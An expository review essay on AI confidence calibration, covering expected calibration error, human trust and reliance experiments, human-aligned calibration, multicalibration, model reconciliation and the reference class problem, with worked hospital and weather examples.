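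People who could see the AI's confidence chose its prediction much more often when confidence was above 80%, while people who couldn't see it relied on the AI about equally at every level. This happened even when participants had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the AI's prediction. By the researchers' definition, showing confidence improved trust calibration.

Showing people the AI's confidence did not make their final predictions significantly more accurate. The AI was right on 75% of the cases, and people on their own were right on 65%. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, including the lowest, because the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. Rejecting a doubtful prediction helps only if the person's own prediction is more likely to be right. At high confidence, people usually agreed with the AI anyway, so seeing its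 confidence could improve few of their predictions.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by using a version of the AI that had no information about marital status. This made no significant difference, but the weaker AI was almost as accurate as the full one (83% compared with 84% on ordinary test data), so knowing marital status probably gave participants little advantage. The experiment was also small, with 36 people in each half. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.66 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones, so it does not rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

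If errors overlap less, the AI's discrimination can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 70% of all questions, whatever the AI's confidence. One AI is right 75% of the time and always gives 75% confidence. Another is right only 70% of the time, but it gives 90% confidence on half of the questions and 50% on the other half, and its accuracy on each half matches its confidence. Both AIs have an ECE of 0. With the first AI, the person should always accept the answer and will be right 75% of the time. With the second, the person can be right 80% of the time by accepting the answers given with 90% confidence and replacing the rest with their own. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives this kind of reversal in a mathematical model, though it assumes that people's confidence in their own answers is perfectly calibrated.

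That assumption is often wrong, so Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to calibrate the person instead of the AI. They measured people's ECE in the same way as a model's and tested three methods of reducing it. Two worked without an AI present: asking people to think of reasons for the opposite answer, and giving them feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. People found the first demanding and liked it less. In a further experiment with AI advice, calibrating people's self-confidence improved their performance. They rejected fewer of the AI's right answers but did not accept fewer of its wrong ones.

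### Exaggerated confidence and better decisions

If people pay too little attention to good advice, making it sound more confident might help them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI. Participants knew that it was right about 80% of the time. Its ECE was 0.074.

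The researchers first studied how 246 people used the unaltered advice. About half the time, people did not change their response at all. A model fitted to this behavior then chose the two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a formula that changes the advice's log-odds $A$ before anyone sees it:

$$\text{displayed probability} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the advice is unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, advice at 60% would appear as 80%, and advice at 80% as 92%. The formula never changes which answer the advice favors or reverses the order of two pieces of advice. Only the displayed numbers differ, so the comparison isolates calibration, which ECE measures, better than most experiments do.

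In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, people improved more with the exaggerated advice on nearly all the tasks. The researchers then tested the same formula on another 50 people per task in Britain, where final accuracy with the exaggerated advice was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The difference in accuracy was significant when they combined the two countries (p = 0.009). With only about 25 people per version in each task, the individual figures are unreliable, and the 8.5 points may partly reflect chance differences between the groups.

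Decisions probably improved because the advice was more accurate than the participants. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and unaided participants were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate, than for sarcasm and income. Schöffer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that how much people rely on an AI is different from how well they decide, though in this case relying on it more happened to improve their decisions.

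The displayed probabilities are exaggerated, and Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users. They say the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They compare the exaggeration to a nudge for people who don't fully understand what 70% means, but the formula applies the same correction to everyone, including users who already interpret probabilities well.

The experiment also could not show how exaggeration affects trust over time. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not notice that the advice was less reliable than its stated confidence implied. With feedback, they might have lost trust, as people in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game did after confident errors. Or they might have learned to discount the numbers, as many of Li and Steyvers' participants did. That would cancel the benefit, and the designer would have to exaggerate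 further to regain it. The researchers assumed that each person's behavior stays the same and left adaptation for later work. They did not test experts either, who would often have more to lose from following the advice.

### When the two confidences conflict

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez offer a different explanation for Vodrahalli and colleagues' result. They consider a person who makes a yes-or-no decision based on their own confidence and the AI's. They call the person rational if raising either confidence, with everything else the same, never makes a yes less likely. For example, a doctor who treats a patient when both confidences are 70% should also treat the patient when both are 80%.

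"Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making" considers people who are more likely to act when their own confidence and the AI's are higher. It proves that in infinitely many possible situations, nobody who follows this sensible rule can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the outcome is, on average, more likely when the person is more confident of it.

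In a small example, a doctor must say whether patients have a disease, and four combinations of confidence are equally common. The table gives the true chance of disease for each combination.

| | Doctor's confidence is low | Doctor's confidence is high |
|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence is 40% | 55% | 25% |
| AI's confidence is 60% | 30% | 90% |

In each row, the disease rate averages out to the AI's stated probability, so the AI's ECE is 0. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the disease is present in 42.5% of the low-confidence cases and 57.5% of the high-confidence ones.

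The best policy is to say yes in the 55% and 90% cases and no in the other two, which is right (55 + 75 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 72.5% of the time. But this means saying yes when both confidences are low and no when only one is high. A doctor who says yes more readily as either confidence rises can't follow this policy, because saying yes in the 55% case would require saying yes in all four. The best this doctor can do is to say yes only when both confidences are high, which is right (45 + 75 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 70% of the time.

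The 2.5-point loss is small compared with the benefit of combining the two sources. Using the AI's number alone would give 60%, and using the doctor's confidence alone would give 57.5%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure the conflict with the maximum alignment error (shortened here to alignment error):

$$\max_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \Bigl[P(Y=1 \mid a, h) - P(Y=1 \mid a', h')\Bigr]$$

Here $a$ is the AI's confidence, $h$ is the person's, and $Y=1$ means that the answer is yes. The formula compares every pair of cases in which neither confidence falls from the first to the second, and finds the largest drop in the true chance that $Y=1$. In the example, the largest drop is from 55% to 25% as the doctor's confidence rises, so the alignment error is 0.30. An AI is perfectly aligned with a person if no pair has a drop. The expected alignment error averages the drops over all the pairs,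 counting pairs without a drop as zero, and is about 0.06 in the example.

If an AI is perfectly aligned, some policy that follows the sensible habit is also the best possible policy. Otherwise, for a person who scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy that follows the habit falls short of the best possible one by at most 2.5 times the alignment error. This limit is very loose, since it allows a loss of 75 points in the example, where the actual loss is 2.5.

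Multicalibration removes the conflict by calibrating the AI separately within several groups of cases, here the doctor's low-confidence and high-confidence cases. The AI would display 55%, 25%, 30% and 90% instead of 40% and 60%, and a doctor who says yes above 50% would be right 72.5% of the time. ECE is 0 before and after, so it does not reflect the improvement. According to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), perfect alignment also lets people learn the best policy more efficiently.

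The drawback is that the AI needs the doctor's confidence as an input before it gives a probability. Two doctors could then get different probabilities for the same patient, which would be hard to explain to the patient. The developers also need enough checked answers for each level of the doctor's confidence.

The same paper tests for these conflicts using 471 Americans' answers to the four kinds of questions, from data Vodrahalli's group had already published. The last three columns give the AUROC of the AI's confidence, people's confidence before the advice, and their confidence after it.

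| Task | ECE | Alignment error | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Paintings | 0.084 | 0.058 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.085 | 0.224 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Income | 0.109 | 0.298 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People using the AI did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, which had the lowest alignment error. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take this as support for their theory. But cities also had the lowest ECE, and the two measures rank all four tasks in the same order, so the data can't show which measure better explains the result. Neither measure predicts how far people fell short of the AI on the other tasks. People nearly matched the AI on the income task, which was the worst aligned, but were almost five points behind on paintings. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge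 caution about their conclusions because the study compares different tasks instead of changing the alignment within one.

### An experiment that varied alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did change the alignment in a later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red, had a chance to change their guess, and finally saw the card. A right guess earned a point worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

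The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. For example, the AI might give a 54% chance of red for two piles, one with 64% red cards and one with 44%. In the least aligned group, players would see too many black cards from the first pile and too many red cards from the second, which would make them more confident of red for the pile with fewer red cards. The bias was reversed in another group and absent in a third. The AI gave the same probabilities for the same piles in all three groups.

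A fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI using data from 302 other players. Each group had about 100 players.

| Cards that players saw | Alignment error | Expected alignment error | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.090 |
| Biased toward the AI's confidence | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 0.036 |
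| Biased toward it, with a realigned AI | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.033 |

When players first chose the color that was less common in the pile, the AI led them to the better choice at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better aligned groups than in the least aligned group. When players had already made the better choice, those in the better aligned groups kept it one or two points less often. Realigning the AI improved both rates by only about two points, and the evidence for the first improvement was weak.

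Among the first three groups, the one with the lowest measured ECE got the least help from the AI. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design in all three, so the differences in measured ECE must come largely from which cards happened to be drawn, and they don't show that a low ECE makes an AI less useful. The AI's true ECE was 0 in every one of these groups, so it could not have predicted the 15-point difference between them. The AI's accuracy and discrimination were also the same by design, so no score computed from its answers alone could have predicted the difference.

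The theory explains only part of the result. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated that the best accuracy a player with the sensible habit could reach was almost the same in every group. Conflicting confidences therefore hardly lowered that maximum, and the groups differed mostly in how close players came to it.

A simpler explanation is that the bias changed whether the AI was right when the player was wrong. For the pile with 44% red cards, players in the least aligned group saw mostly red cards and the AI also favored red, so both pointed to the wrong color. When the bias went the other way, it could mislead players only about piles for which the AI favored the right color. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their own result, that people and the AI struggled with the same cases.

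### Useful reliance and reported trust

ECE is more closely related to useful reliance, in which people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, than to reported trust. If users believe the displayed probability and have no other information, miscalibration can worsen their decisions by at most twice the ECE. Nobody has proved a similar limit for trust ratings.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, a calibrated AI improved people's accuracy more than overconfident and underconfident versions did, though trust ratings did not differ significantly. Fregosi and colleagues also found a large gain in accuracy, but they varied discrimination rather than calibration. Nizri and colleagues' participants gave similar trust ratings to forecasts that affected their actions differently, so a measure could in principle predict people's actions without predicting their trust, or the reverse.

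Overconfidence reduced the benefit of advice in Li and colleagues' experiment but increased it in Vodrahalli and colleagues'. The gap in ability between adviser and user may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' AI was only about five points more accurate than people on their own, and people who followed it too readily gave up many right answers. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, the advice on paintings was 26 points more accurate, so following it more often was nearly always an improvement. ECE can't distinguish these two situations because it includes no information about the user.

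A developer can use ECE to check that displayed probabilities won't badly mislead people who take them literally. To find out whether displaying them improves decisions, the developer also has to measure how often the intended users are right without the AI, and on which cases. A display that helped the public date paintings could easily make an art historian worse at dating them.

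## From a score on a test set to trust in one prediction

A doctor reads that a risk model has an ECE of 0.02, and the model then gives one patient a 60% chance of falling ill. The score is a reason to trust that 60% only if the test measured calibration accurately and the doctor's patients resemble the ones in the test. Even then, the doctor has to assume that what happened to other patients with a prediction of 60% is a good guide to what will happen to this one.

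### Measuring ECE

The choice of bins can change ECE a great deal, and wide bins can hide miscalibration. System A had an ECE of 0.10 with one bin for its answers at 90% confidence and another for those at 60%. If the evaluator had put all 100 answers in a single bin, the ECE would have been 0, because average confidence and accuracy were both 75%.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few answers and its accuracy varies by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 60 answers with about 70% confidence, and an evaluator divides them into ten groups of six. No group can have an accuracy of exactly 70%, since four right answers out of six make 67% and five make 83%. ECE averages the sizes of these gaps, so gaps above and below 70% don't cancel, and the measured ECE will be about 0.15 on average, although the true value is 0.

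For a perfectly calibrated system with confidence near $p$, and $n$ answers in $M$ equal groups, the average result is approximately

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{n}}.$$

The table shows what this means at 70% confidence.

| Number of answers | ECE with 1 group | ECE with 10 groups | ECE with 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

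Halving this sampling error takes four times as many answers. If two models have ECEs of 0.05 and 0.08 on the same 200 questions, the difference may be due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.08 with its answers grouped into ten confidence ranges.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied the problem with simulated models whose true calibration they knew. They gave a perfectly calibrated model the same spread of confidence as a real image classifier and tested it on 200 cases with 15 bins, a million times over. It systematically appeared to be badly calibrated. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so small tests are least fair to the best systems. (They used a version of ECE that squares the gaps.)

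The bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong correction. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on ten image classifiers and used fitted curves to estimate which worked best for each. That method had the lowest standard ECE for only three of the ten classifiers, but the lowest score on their proposed alternative for seven. The alternative puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next.

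With unlimited data, chance variation disappears and binned ECE comes out too low, because bins tend to hide errors. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls these two sources of error statistical bias and binning bias, respectively. Using more bins reduces binning bias but increases statistical bias.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. Its method uses part of the data to estimate whether the system is overconfident or underconfident at each level of confidence. On the remaining answers, it averages the differences between confidence and outcome, counting a difference as positive if it is in the estimated direction and negative if it is not. Suppose a system states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time. If the method correctly identifies overconfidence, each wrong answer counts as +0.8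 and each right one as −0.2, so the average is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.10, the true gap. If the system is perfectly calibrated, the positive and negative values cancel on average.

A wrong guess about the direction lowers the estimate, so on average the method never overstates miscalibration but can understate it. Understating it is the riskier mistake for someone deciding whether to trust a system. Berta and colleagues also show that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting. Still, a developer with tens of thousands of checked answers can measure calibration quite well, and the remaining problems would exist even if the measurement were exact.

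### When the patients change

Suppose a hospital has followed 100 patients, 25 in each of four groups. One model predicts their risk from age alone and another from smoking alone.

| | Fell ill | Age model | Smoking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older smokers | 18 of 25 (72%) | 60% | 50% |
| Older non-smokers | 12 of 25 (48%) | 60% | 30% |
| Younger smokers | 7 of 25 (28%) | 20% | 50% |
| Younger non-smokers | 3 of 25 (12%) | 20% | 30% |

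Thirty of the 50 older patients fell ill, as did 10 of the 50 younger ones. The age model therefore has an ECE of 0. But it underestimates risk by 12 percentage points for older smokers and 8 for younger smokers, and it overestimates risk by the same amounts for older and younger non-smokers. Its ECE is 0.10 among smokers and 0.10 among non-smokers. These errors don't appear in the overall score because they cancel within each age group.

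The errors stop canceling when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the hospital sells the age model to a clinic where only 10 of the 50 older patients smoke, and the risk in each of the four groups is the same as before. About 53% of the clinic's older patients will fall ill, but the model still gives them a 60% risk. It is now overconfident, although neither the disease nor the model has changed. A new treatment or a new strain of the disease could make calibration even worse, because it would change the risks themselves.

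Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*, expects that hospitals commonly check a model's calibration before doctors use it but only sporadically afterwards. Hullman thinks one reason to keep a doctor involved is that the doctor might notice when the model's assumptions no longer hold. The doctor at the clinic could notice this only by knowing that the model ignores smoking and that the patients whose data was used to develop it smoked more.

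People sometimes change the mix of cases on purpose. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) describes a bank whose credit model underestimates the risk of one group of customers. If members of that group find out, more of them will apply for loans. The bank's predictions were calibrated for its old customers, but they are not guaranteed to be calibrated for the new ones.

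Past calibration is still evidence about new cases if they come from the same population. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, bounds how often a test sample would hide a large average error. If predictions are 20 points too high on average over a whole population, at most about 10% of possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 5 points. With samples of 500, the figure is at most 0.4%. The real shares are lower. But the bound concerns the average difference between predictions and outcomes, so overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another. It also doesn't apply if the clinic's patients come from a different population.

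### Two calibrated models, one patient

An older non-smoker now comes to the original hospital, where the mix of patients is unchanged. The age model gives this patient a 60% risk and the smoking model gives 30%. Half of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers fell ill, so the smoking model, like the age model, has an ECE of 0. ECE therefore gives the doctor no reason to prefer either number. Among the 25 older non-smokers, 48% fell ill.

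The 48% uses both facts about the patient, but a third fact could change it. Suppose the hospital also recorded whether a parent had the disease. Ten of the 25 older non-smokers had such a parent, and nine of those ten fell ill, compared with three of the other 15. The patient's risk is then 90% or 20%, depending on the parents. More facts would split these groups again, until the patient was the only member of a group and the hospital had no other cases in it from which to estimate the risk.

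Smaller groups also give less reliable frequencies. With 30 cases among 50 older patients, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 46% to 72%. With 12 cases among 25 older non-smokers, it runs from about 30% to 67%. The second figure fits the patient better but is less certain, so a doctor has to decide how much certainty to give up for a better fit.

### The reference class problem

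John Venn wrote about this difficulty in the 19th century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of similar cases used to assign a probability to one case. Every person belongs to many such groups, the outcome's frequency differs between them, and the data do not show which group to use.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, retell a puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that Alfred failed to pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we think of Alfred as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian. (With these particular numbers, a careful reader can work out the answer. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven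 payers, but only ten people paid, so one person must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If 12 people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

The statistician Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, asks what it would mean for one person to have a risk at all. In one example, Sam wants to know the chance of dying within 12 months. An insurer can find people with the same age, sex, smoking habits and diet and see how many died. Dawid regards this as useful information about people like Sam, but the figure depends on which characteristics the insurer picks, and it leaves out everything else the insurer knows about Sam. Adding more characteristics might bring the figure to a stable value, a "deep" risk for Sam, but there is little evidence that it would, because the data soon contain too few matching people to tell.

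Lily Hu bases an argument about risk scores and fairness on this problem. In Hu's example, people with a risk score of 8 fall into eight equal groups by race, age and sex. The score is calibrated by race and by age, because 80% of the white people with an 8 have the predicted outcome, as do the same share of the Black people, the 20-year-olds and the 35-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, because the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. That score corresponds to an outcome rate of 80% if we group her by race alone or age alone, 67.5% by sex alone, and 70% by all three.

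A judge who hears only that the scores are calibrated by race might conclude that an 8 means an 80% chance for everyone. Hu argues that this conclusion assumes race is the right reference class for every person scored, and that nobody has defended that assumption. The mistake is easy to overlook because standard examples describe people by a single feature, such as which of two rooms they are in. A judge who had a general method for finding the right reference class could also look up the frequency in that class, and would not need to be told that the scores are calibrated.

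People who use chatbots face the same problem with less information. Suppose a parent asks for a child's dose of a rare drug, and the chatbot gives an answer with 80% confidence. Perhaps 80% of all its answers with that confidence are right, but the figure is 90% for answers about medicine and only 50% for answers about children's doses. The parent could reasonably want the last figure, which the company that makes the chatbot may never have measured.

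The choice of reference class also matters when a doctor is accused of negligence, the case Hullman raises. A doctor who relied on the age model could cite its perfect ECE, but the patient's lawyer could reply that the hospital's records showed the patient did not smoke.

### How to be calibrated without studying the weather

The algorithms that become calibrated just by tracking their own record go back to 1998 work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. According to Höltgen, Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who uses some randomness can reach a low ECE under very mild assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

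Randomness is necessary because an opponent can defeat any fixed rule. Suppose the opponent sees each forecast and then decides the weather. If the forecast chance of rain is 50% or higher, the opponent keeps the day dry, and otherwise the opponent makes it rain. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 points. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing at random between two nearby numbers after the opponent has decided the weather.

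Foster and Vohra's method minimizes a kind of regret, which is how much better the forecaster would have scored by replacing every forecast of, say, 40% with some other number. A simpler method shows the principle. The forecaster uses only round percentages and records how often it rained after each one. Suppose it has said 40% on 20 days and it rained on 10 of them, which is 2 more than the forecasts implied. It has said 50% on another 20 days and it rained on 6 of them, which is 4 fewer than the forecasts implied. So its 40% forecasts have been too low and its 50% forecasts too high.

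The forecaster now says 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. Rain would make the record for 40% worse and the record for 50% better, and a dry day would do the reverse. If larger past errors count for more, these probabilities make the two effects almost cancel whether or not it rains. The small remainder comes from the ten-point gap between the two forecasts, so a finer scale allows calibration closer to perfect. There is always a neighboring pair like this unless some forecast already has a perfect record, because 0% can never have been too high and 100% can never have been too low.

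This forecaster doesn't use cloud or pressure data, yet its ECE will be close to 0 in the long run. Höltgen notes that such methods often end up predicting the average frequency, much as System B does.

Real weather models and chatbots do not work this way, so the result doesn't suggest that their probabilities are uninformative. But it does show that a low ECE cannot give someone a reason to trust tomorrow's forecast. That reason has to come from something else, such as good discrimination or an understanding of how the forecaster uses the evidence.

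### Calibration within many groups

One reply is to test the forecaster more strictly, and Dawid describes a series of such tests. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster always says 50%. The forecaster passes the ordinary calibration test but fails a test on only the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. An even stricter test checks any set of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

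If two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test of this kind, their forecasts must converge. Dawid calls this result remarkable because it determines individual probabilities from group frequencies alone. But it holds only in the limit, so either forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts, including tomorrow's, and still pass. No algorithm can guarantee that it will pass all the tests. The probabilities also depend on the information used, so a forecaster with better instruments would arrive at different ones. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist.

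Multicalibration, the method that resolved the conflict between a doctor's confidence and an AI's, is a version of this idea for limited data. Computer scientists introduced it in 2018. It requires a model to be calibrated within each group the developer chooses, and the groups can overlap. In the hospital example, they could be older patients, younger patients, smokers and non-smokers. The age model fails because it underestimates smokers' risk. A model whose only inputs are age and smoking status can be perfectly calibrated within all four groups only if it uses the frequencies in the table, so it would give an older non-smoker 48%.

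That settles the disagreement between 60% and 30%, but not the question about the parents. One model could give all 25 older non-smokers 48%, and another could give 90% to those with an affected parent and 20% to the rest. Both would be calibrated within all four groups. The developer could add family history to the collection, but each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of combinations. Ten facts make 1,024 combinations, so having 25 patients in each would take 25,600.

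In another post from 2024, Hullman doubts that developers can easily solve the problem of communicating uncertainty by using a multicalibrated model, as some theorists suggest, partly because there are far fewer experiments on multicalibration than on other methods. Some medical statisticians consider calibration for every combination of characteristics utopian and think ordinary calibration is enough. Others agree that it needs too much data, but still recommend testing for it to find groups that a model serves badly. Their advice seems sensible, since a hospital can check whether its model fails for smokers without calibrating it for every combination.

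Hu objects that multicalibration makes progress only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. No imperfect model can be calibrated within every group, because one can always define a group that contains only the people it got wrong. That group is artificial and nobody could have identified it beforehand, but Hu's objection depends only on the weaker claim that the developer's collection will always omit some of the groups a person belongs to.

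### Making two models agree

Roth and Tolbert accept that nobody can solve the problem for one person, but argue that it becomes easier when a model makes predictions about many people. If two models give different predictions for a large share of patients, those patients are themselves a reference class, and the hospital can check what happened to them.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) turns this into a procedure. Here is a simplified version, applied to the two hospital models. The age model predicts a 60% risk for each of the 50 older patients. The smoking model predicts a lower risk for all of them, 40% on average. In fact 60% of them fell ill, so the procedure adds 20 points to each of the smoking model's predictions for this group. The smoking model also averages 40% for the 50 younger patients, but only 20% of them fell ill, so the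 procedure subtracts 20 points from each of those predictions.

The smoking model now predicts risks of 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% for the four groups. Its average for smokers is 50%, compared with the age model's 40%, and half of the smokers fell ill. This time the age model was wrong, so its predictions for smokers rise by 10 points. By the same reasoning, its predictions for non-smokers fall by 10 points, and the two models now give the same prediction for everyone.

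| | Observed rate | Age model before | Smoking model before | Both models after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older smokers | 72% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Older non-smokers | 48% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Younger smokers | 28% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Younger non-smokers | 12% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| ECE | – | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | – | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The Brier score improves for both models, and the older non-smoker gets a prediction of 50% instead of 60% or 30%, but ECE worsens from 0 to 0.02. A hospital that chose models by ECE would go back to the original two, although their predictions were much further from the observed rates.

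With real data, the procedure stops once the models' predictions differ by no more than a chosen margin for nearly everyone. Each correction reduces the squared error of one model, so the procedure cannot go on for long. Roth and Tolbert conclude that two equally well-supported models can never disagree substantially about a large share of people, as long as both sides accept the same data and allow the correction to produce a new kind of model. The correction to the smoking model, for instance, made it depend on age.

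Roth and colleagues promise only that the models will agree, not that they will be correct. In the example, both models end up two points away from every observed rate, and the procedure stops because they no longer disagree. They would also agree about a patient whose parent had the disease, since neither uses that fact. Some questions of this kind can't be settled with any amount of outcome data. If it rains on half of all days at random, nobody can tell whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether the wet days were fixed long in advance.

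They also discuss Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two models still disagree. They cannot say what Kasey's true probability is. But because such people are few, an organization can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is better for the person. This is a practical answer to the demand for accountability, but it helps only if the organization keeps a second model and looks for disagreements.

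### Random forecasts and prediction sets

Zhao and colleagues try to guarantee calibration for each individual. They study models that predict a probability distribution over a quantity, such as a person's income. Individual calibration would mean, for example, that each person's income has a 50% chance of falling below the median predicted for that person. No test can verify this for an ordinary model, because the data usually contain only one outcome for each person.

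They make the forecast random. Suppose Alice earns $50,000. A randomized model might predict a median of $45,000 half the time and $55,000 the other half, so her income is below the predicted median exactly half the time. The model is then calibrated for Alice, and it cannot be systematically too high or too low for any group that includes her. In their experiments, models trained this way had smaller calibration errors on protected groups that nobody had specified in advance, and they lost the simulated bank less money when customers tried to exploit it.

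However, the guarantee comes from the model's randomness and does not require more information about Alice. Two people with identical records could get different forecasts, and so could one person who asked twice. A bank might accept this to protect itself against manipulation, but a patient would have good reason to object. A doctor could hardly justify a treatment on the grounds that the model randomly drew a high number.

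Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. A system might return a set of three possible skin diseases instead of one diagnosis with a probability, and such sets are guaranteed to contain the right disease at least 90% of the time. To build the sets, the developer takes, say, 99 past cases with known diagnoses and scores each one, with higher scores when the model assigned a lower probability to the right disease. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the set includes every disease whose score is no higher than the threshold.

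If the new patient is like the other 99, the score of the patient's true disease is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The method works even with a bad model, though the sets will be large. It fails if the new patient comes from a different population, but researchers have developed versions that adjust for known changes or keep updating the threshold.

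Like calibration, the 90% is an average. If the sets contain the right disease for 95% of patients with common skin types and 70% of patients with rare ones, and the common types make up 80% of patients, the average is 90%. Hullman and colleagues report that some applied papers wrongly describe these sets as "personalized" or "individualized". Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful sets for each kind of patient separately. A developer can get a guarantee for chosen groups, but that takes more data, as multicalibration does. The sets also don't show which of the three diseases is most likely, so a doctor may find them harder to act on than a calibrated probability.

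### Choosing where calibration matters

Höltgen thinks the reference class problem is not really a problem. On this account, every probability is the output of a method that keeps some facts about a situation, ignores the rest and computes a number from the facts it keeps. There is no true probability that this number should match. People can instead ask whether a method's predictions add up to the right number of events on the sets of cases they care about, and they can choose a method that guarantees this.

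In the hospital example, the choice of model depends on the purpose. A manager who needs to know how many beds to prepare can use either model, because both correctly predict 40 cases among the 100 patients. A clinic that treats only the 50 smokers should avoid the age model, because it predicts 20 cases among them when 25 will fall ill.

For someone who makes the same decision repeatedly, the losses from each mistake determine the relevant sets. Höltgen considers a person who loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 points by getting wet without one. This person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. For the person to predict the total loss from this rule, the forecasts need to be right on average over the days with forecasts above 25% and over the days with forecasts below it. If wind makes the umbrella useless, the person also needs forecasts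 that are calibrated on windy days.

This is a convincing account of what calibration is for, but it leaves open who chooses the sets. A hospital may want a model calibrated over all its patients, while a patient wants one calibrated for people with the same history, and one model may not satisfy both. Dawid suggests that the law could specify which characteristics a risk assessment should use, at least for decisions such as parole. People could then appeal if the assessment had left out something important about their case, though they would have to make the argument themselves.

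Höltgen also recognizes that someone who must choose a cancer treatment once, unlike someone who decides every day whether to carry an umbrella, cannot count on gains and losses evening out over many similar choices. A method's good record still gives that person some reason to expect the more probable outcome, but Höltgen thinks it may be sensible to be more cautious than usual. For the older non-smoker, this could mean preparing for the 60% risk, even though the other model has an equally good ECE and gives 30%.
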